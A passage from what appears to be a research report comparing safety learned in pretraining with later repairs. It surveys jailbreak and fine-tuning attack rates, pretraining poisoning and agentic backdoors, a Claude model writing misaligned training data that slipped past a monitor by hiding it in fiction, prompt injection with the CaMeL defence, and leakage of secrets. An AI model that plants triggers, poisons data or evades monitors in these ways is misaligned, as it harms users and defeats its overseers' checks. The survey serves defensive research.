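| Post-trained teacher corrects the student's answers | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| Student imitates SafeLM's answers | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| SafeLM corrects the student's answers | 0.2% | 5.2% |
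| SafeLM itself | 0.2% | 0.8% |

All five looked safe at first, so a test before fine-tuning would not have shown the difference. The transfer worked only when SafeLM corrected answers the student had written. SafeLM would rarely begin a harmful answer, so a student that only copies SafeLM seldom sees how to stop partway through one. The post-trained teacher could not pass on the same durability, which suggests SafeLM had learned something that ordinary safety training does not provide.

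Yet the student acquired its own safety after pretraining, so the transfer's success weakens the claim that a model must learn safety early to keep it. The transfer also worked on larger models from another family, though less well. On Llama 3 8B, attacks succeeded 11.9% of the time after the mathematics training, compared with 16.7% after ordinary safety training. In a model that handles both images and text, the corresponding rates after harmless fine-tuning were 8.8% and 33.3%.

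Shang and colleagues used the same technique, with a model from *Deep Ignorance* as the teacher, to make a student model forget dangerous biology. After the mathematics training, the student's score on biology questions rose only from 31.3% to 32.0%. With the unlearning method RMU, it rose from 28.1% to 36.3%. The published test did not include retraining on biology papers, which would be a harder challenge because mathematics contains no biology.

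Harmful examples in the fine-tuning data soon erased the student's advantage. When they made up 10% of the data, attacks succeeded 51.0% of the time on the student and 57.4% on the model with ordinary safety training. At 20% and above, there was little difference between the two. SafeLM itself was more resistant, with attacks succeeding 23.2% of the time at 20% harmful data and 40.8% at 40%. But *Beyond Safe Data* reports that attacks on SafeLM succeeded more than 75% of the time after repeated training on a set made up almost entirely of harmful answers, and more than 60% with SafeBeam switched on.

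### Early, or merely more?

None of the main comparisons gives two models the same safety text at different points in training, so none of them can show that early safety training lasts longer.

| Study | Version with more early safety text | Version with later safety text |
|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues, warning tags | Tags throughout pretraining and again in post-training | Tags only in post-training |
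| Sam and colleagues | Interventions for all 600 billion tokens | Interventions for the last 240 billion |
| Tice and colleagues | About 5.5 billion tokens of good stories | About 0.5 billion |
| *Beyond Safe Data* | Verdicts throughout 100 billion tokens and in post-training | Verdicts only in post-training |

In every row the early version also had more safety text, which should favour it. But the late version nearly matched it in the study of AI stories and sometimes beat it in the study of starting times. The early version did clearly better where the late one had only an ordinary, much smaller post-training dataset. This fits the view that the quantity and variety of safety text matter more than when the model sees it. Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity is consistent with this, since it depends on how much data a model has learned from and ignores the order.

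Glarou and Jaggi held the amount constant and found that starting later made the effect harder to undo. But they studied suppressing knowledge, which may work differently from teaching behaviour.

A developer might still prefer pretraining for practical reasons. It uses so much text that the developer can mix in billions of tokens about safety without adding a separate round of training. But a developer could also continue training a finished base model on the same material.

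The models in these experiments are small, which limits what the results can settle. None has more than 8 billion parameters, and most have 1.7 billion. SafeLM's MMLU score is close to the 25% that random guessing would give, so it could give a criminal little useful help even when it complies, and its attack success rate mainly measures how often it complies. Safety added in post-training may also catch up in larger models. *Beyond Safe Data* tested models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters and found that verdicts in both pretraining and post-training gave the best protection at every size. But the models with verdicts only in post-training improved quickly at recognising unsafe text as they grew, which narrowed the gap on that skill.

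The attacks were also mostly weak. Fine-tuning on school mathematics is a realistic way to weaken a safeguard by accident, so a safeguard that survives it is useful to any company whose customers fine-tune its models. Its survival is little evidence that it would withstand someone trying to remove it. The automatically found strings were a stronger test, but attacks of this type search for text that makes the model start its answer by complying. If the model regularly judges the safety of its own answer, an adaptive attacker would search for text that makes it judge that answer safe. Nasr and colleagues broke many post-training defences only after tailoring their attacks in this way, and safety-pretrained models have not yet faced a comparable test.

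## Which attacks remain when safety is built in from the start?

Safety learned in pretraining depends on the pretraining text, much of which comes from web pages that strangers can edit. Attackers can plant documents on those pages before the model is trained, which is called data poisoning. They can also still misuse abilities that every useful assistant needs, such as sending email. Building safety in from the start also makes mistakes slower to correct.

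### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Most poisoning research concerns backdoors, in which a hidden trigger switches on unwanted behaviour. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. If the threshold were 0.1%, for example, an attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens to poison a model trained on 260 billion.

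In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly affects whether an attack works. The team, from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, generally giving larger models more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data to create a backdoor, which was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, rose by more than 50.

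The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text, which is about 1/600 of the share previously assumed necessary.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, they needed roughly as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. An attacker could probably plant far more than 250 documents. The team cites a 2023 estimate that someone could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset.

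However, the backdoor Souly and colleagues tested made the model produce gibberish, which is a mild harm, and they did not test whether it survived realistic post-training. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a more dangerous backdoor can survive. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made an agent run a program chosen by the attacker. The table shows how often the attack worked at least once in 32 tries, after three stages of clean post-training.

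| Parameters | Trigger that can occur in ordinary requests | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents ran the attacker's program in at most 0.06% of samples and scored about as well as unpoisoned models on ability tests, so ordinary testing would not reveal the backdoor. The attack used about 240 times as many poisoned tokens as the 250 documents contained, but the largest model was still slightly vulnerable when only one token in 200,000 was poisoned.

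If what a model learns during pretraining lasts, then so does anything an attacker teaches it at that stage. But timing may not be the main reason this backdoor lasted. Backdoors that researchers implanted after pretraining have also survived safety training, and in both cases the later training did not include the trigger.

Some poisoning attacks may follow a different rule. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes fine-tuning that made models favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. It reports that success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, because 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. This is weak evidence, since the results would also match if 2,000 poisoned examples were already enough for the full effect.

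### Harmful data that passes inspection

A developer can screen training data for harmful content, but an attacker can try to fool the classifier that does the screening. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They asked a Claude model to write fine-tuning data that would make a small research model misaligned and would also get past a monitor resembling the company's own. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

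The test deliberately favoured the attacker. Outsiders would rarely have the monitor to practise against, and Anthropic has other defences. But the result is awkward for safety pretraining, which also uses stories to teach good behaviour, so a developer can't solve the problem by removing fiction from the training data.

Removing the visibly harmful parts of a document may not be enough either. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) studied models fine-tuned on artificial records of AI agents at work, written by another model that researchers had prompted to act harmfully. Deleting the harmful actions did not remove the misalignment that the records caused. The paper explains that this misalignment might come from the choice of words or the order of the actions, but the experiments do not show which.

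Even a test that trains a model on the suspicious data can miss the danger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean examples of the same kind. In one experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt contained that name, and never otherwise.

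They found the same effect in three other experiments, including one on a simple image classifier.

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data without the clean contrast | With clean contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like a person from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading other handwritten digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

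The untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, so a developer who tested only the poisoned data might have seen nothing worrying.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always appear together, so training tends to link the behaviour to the task of continuing number lists. Nothing unusual then happens in an ordinary conversation. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. The share of the behaviour that the fine-tuned model shows when it meets the trigger is

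L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure, in numbers of examples, the original model's resistance to linking the behaviour with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated examples (q = 0) leaves it at 3%.

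The formula reproduces the general shape of the results, but it doesn't explain why a very large number of poisoned examples can work without clean data. The language experiments were limited to fine-tuning two small models. Nobody has shown that the effect occurs in pretraining, where contrasting clean text would be plentiful.

### Finding the poison

Defenders have an advantage against data poisoning that they lack against jailbreaks, where attackers can usually study a fixed defence. As Souly and colleagues point out, an attacker who poisons data has to choose the documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the dataset and the finished model.

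The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups defences by when they act. Before training, developers can remove suspicious examples. During training, they can limit the effect of unreliable ones. After training, they can use a small set of trusted data to detect a backdoor or remove it through further training.

Several recent defences against data poisoning during fine-tuning look promising. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) estimates how much each training example influences the model, then repeats the calculation with the text's sentiment reversed. Comparing the two estimates helps identify poisoned examples without any knowledge of the attack. *SCOUT* (2025) targets triggers made of medical terms, which escape detectors that look for odd wording because they blend into healthcare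 text. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), the defender deliberately poisoned 1% of the training data, which reduced the success of the attackers' backdoors to nearly zero. Smaller amounts failed against the stronger triggers.

These results resemble the early ones for jailbreak defences, many of which also had attack success rates near zero before anyone tailored an attack to them. *SCOUT* leaves adaptive attackers to future work. Clarke and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, removing features that identify where each example came from, such as a distinctive template, so that they can't serve as triggers.

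### Facts a model can work out for itself

Even if a developer avoids poisoning and removes every document that states a dangerous fact, the remaining documents may contain enough hints for a model to infer the fact.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, studied this ability with harmless facts. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on about 5,000 statements, each giving the distance or direction between a known city and an unnamed one with a label like "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the unnamed one, so no single statement identified it. The model had to combine many statements to work out that the city was, for instance, Paris.

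When asked directly, the model named the right city 56% of the time. It also chose the correct local food with a probability of 57% when the wrong answers were dishes from neighbouring countries. It did this without writing out any reasoning, so a developer monitoring its answers would not have seen the inference.

Its performance on other tasks was uneven:

- After training on individual coin flips, models could usually tell a coin that lands heads 80% of the time from one that does so 70% of the time, though only by a slight difference in the probabilities they gave to each answer. The researchers correctly classified 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models in this way. A statistician would need at least 122 flips to make this distinction with 90% confidence.
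- After training on inputs and outputs of unnamed functions, the model could often write a correct definition of simple ones such as x + 14, but it struggled with more complex ones.
- When each example came from one of two functions and nothing identified which, the model did better than chance at naming the pair but still did poorly.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. Even so, Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to infer dangerous facts, because that would require much more complex reasoning. The experiments also made inference easier than it would be in practice. The hints came in thousands of similar examples, while hints in pretraining data are scattered among irrelevant documents. The model had also already learned about Paris, so it only had to connect a new label to that knowledge. A model trained on filtered data would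 have to reconstruct the missing knowledge.

Later research has found related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) notes that models trained to make risky choices can describe themselves as risky. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models learn more from a source when other training data suggests it is reliable. Neither finding concerns dangerous knowledge that a developer has removed.

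The models in *Deep Ignorance* provide a more direct test. The filter left much general biology in the training data, yet the filtered models scored only about chance when they had to complete answers about the missing subjects, so they evidently had not inferred much. But they had only 6.9 billion parameters, and the better results for GPT-4 suggest that larger models might infer more. *Beyond Safe Data* also showed, in an experiment with invented drugs, that a small model can answer forbidden questions by reversing facts it was allowed to learn. Newer models that reason at length could combine hints while answering as well as during training, especially if someone supplies the missing facts in the prompt.

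### Attacks that need no forbidden knowledge

Filtering training data cannot prevent most prompt injections, because they misuse abilities the model needs. An email assistant, for example, has to know how to forward a message, and an attack works by getting it to forward the wrong message to the wrong person. Even a model with excellent values could make this mistake if it wrongly believed the instruction came from its user.

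CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, tries to limit the damage even if an injection fools the model. It separates the user's instructions from the material the agent reads:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and in what order.
2. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts the values the program needs, such as a date or an address.
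3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its origin.
4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks these labels against security rules and can block the action or ask the user to approve it.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report to a colleague whose address is in some meeting notes. Text hidden in the notes cannot make the assistant search the user's bank messages, because the program contains no such step. It could still replace the colleague's address with the attacker's. The labels are meant to prevent this, since a rule could use them to forbid sending reports to an address that comes from an untrusted document.

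CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add actions to the program and that data can go only where the rules allow. This holds even if the models are easily fooled, provided that the software works correctly and the rules are right. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a simple list of permitted tools. If such a list allows email, an attacker can still use an injection to send private data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL also checks where the data came from.

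CaMeL's designers reported that an agent using it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That loss is much smaller than with the PIGuard filter, which roughly halved the number of tasks an agent completed.

CaMeL's guarantee does not cover jailbreaks, in which the user seeks harmful help. A malicious web page can also cause a false summary of that page, as long as the summary triggers no forbidden action. CaMeL does not suit tasks that require following the instructions in an email. Someone also has to write the security rules, and users who must approve many actions may stop reading the requests.

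The software has weaknesses too. CaMeL writes its programs in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that some features of Python make it hard to verify in advance where information can flow, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

Models can also leak information through text that looks harmless. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that when a model has a secret in its prompt and correctly refuses to reveal it, its other answers still contain some information about the secret. An attacking model trained with reinforcement learning used this to extract full US Social Security numbers from agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A system like CaMeL could prevent such leaks only by treating everything the model writes after seeing the secret as secret too, which would rule out many ordinary uses.

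CaMeL is a post-hoc repair by this report's definition, because developers add it to a finished model. But it offers a stronger guarantee against the attacks it covers than any known change to pretraining.

### How long a correction takes

A leading model takes weeks or months to pretrain, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the developer then has to repeat post-training and safety testing. Developers can change filters much faster. Anthropic's repair to Fable 5 took at most 18 days, including talks with the government, and retraining a classifier alone might take a day or so. If pretraining takes one to three months and a filter repair takes one to 18 days, correcting a pretraining mistake takes about 2 to 90 times as long.

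The gap in computation is much larger. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for post-training methods to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip. Pretraining one of the *Deep Ignorance* models took more than 15,000 chip-hours, at least 30,000 times as much. The two projects had different aims, so this ratio is only a rough comparison.

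If a developer relied on repairs alone, slow repairs would greatly favour attackers. An expert who needs 100 hours to find each new attack would have a working one 19% of the time if each repair took a day, and 96% of the time if each took three months.

If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the training data, the first will appear, on average, after only 0.4% of the training. A developer who returned to a copy of the model from before that point would therefore have to repeat almost the whole run. It might be better to return to the point at which the model had seen 100 of the documents, since Souly and colleagues found that 100 were too few to create their backdoor. That point comes about 40% of the way through, so the developer would still have to repeat 60% of the run, and other backdoors might need fewer documents.

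Some mistakes can be fixed without repeating pretraining. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of training on stories about well-behaved AI by adding a small amount of that training to a finished base model. A company that hosts its model can also use a filter to guard against a flaw while it trains a replacement. The developer of an open-weight model can't do either for copies people have already downloaded, so it has to find the mistake before release.
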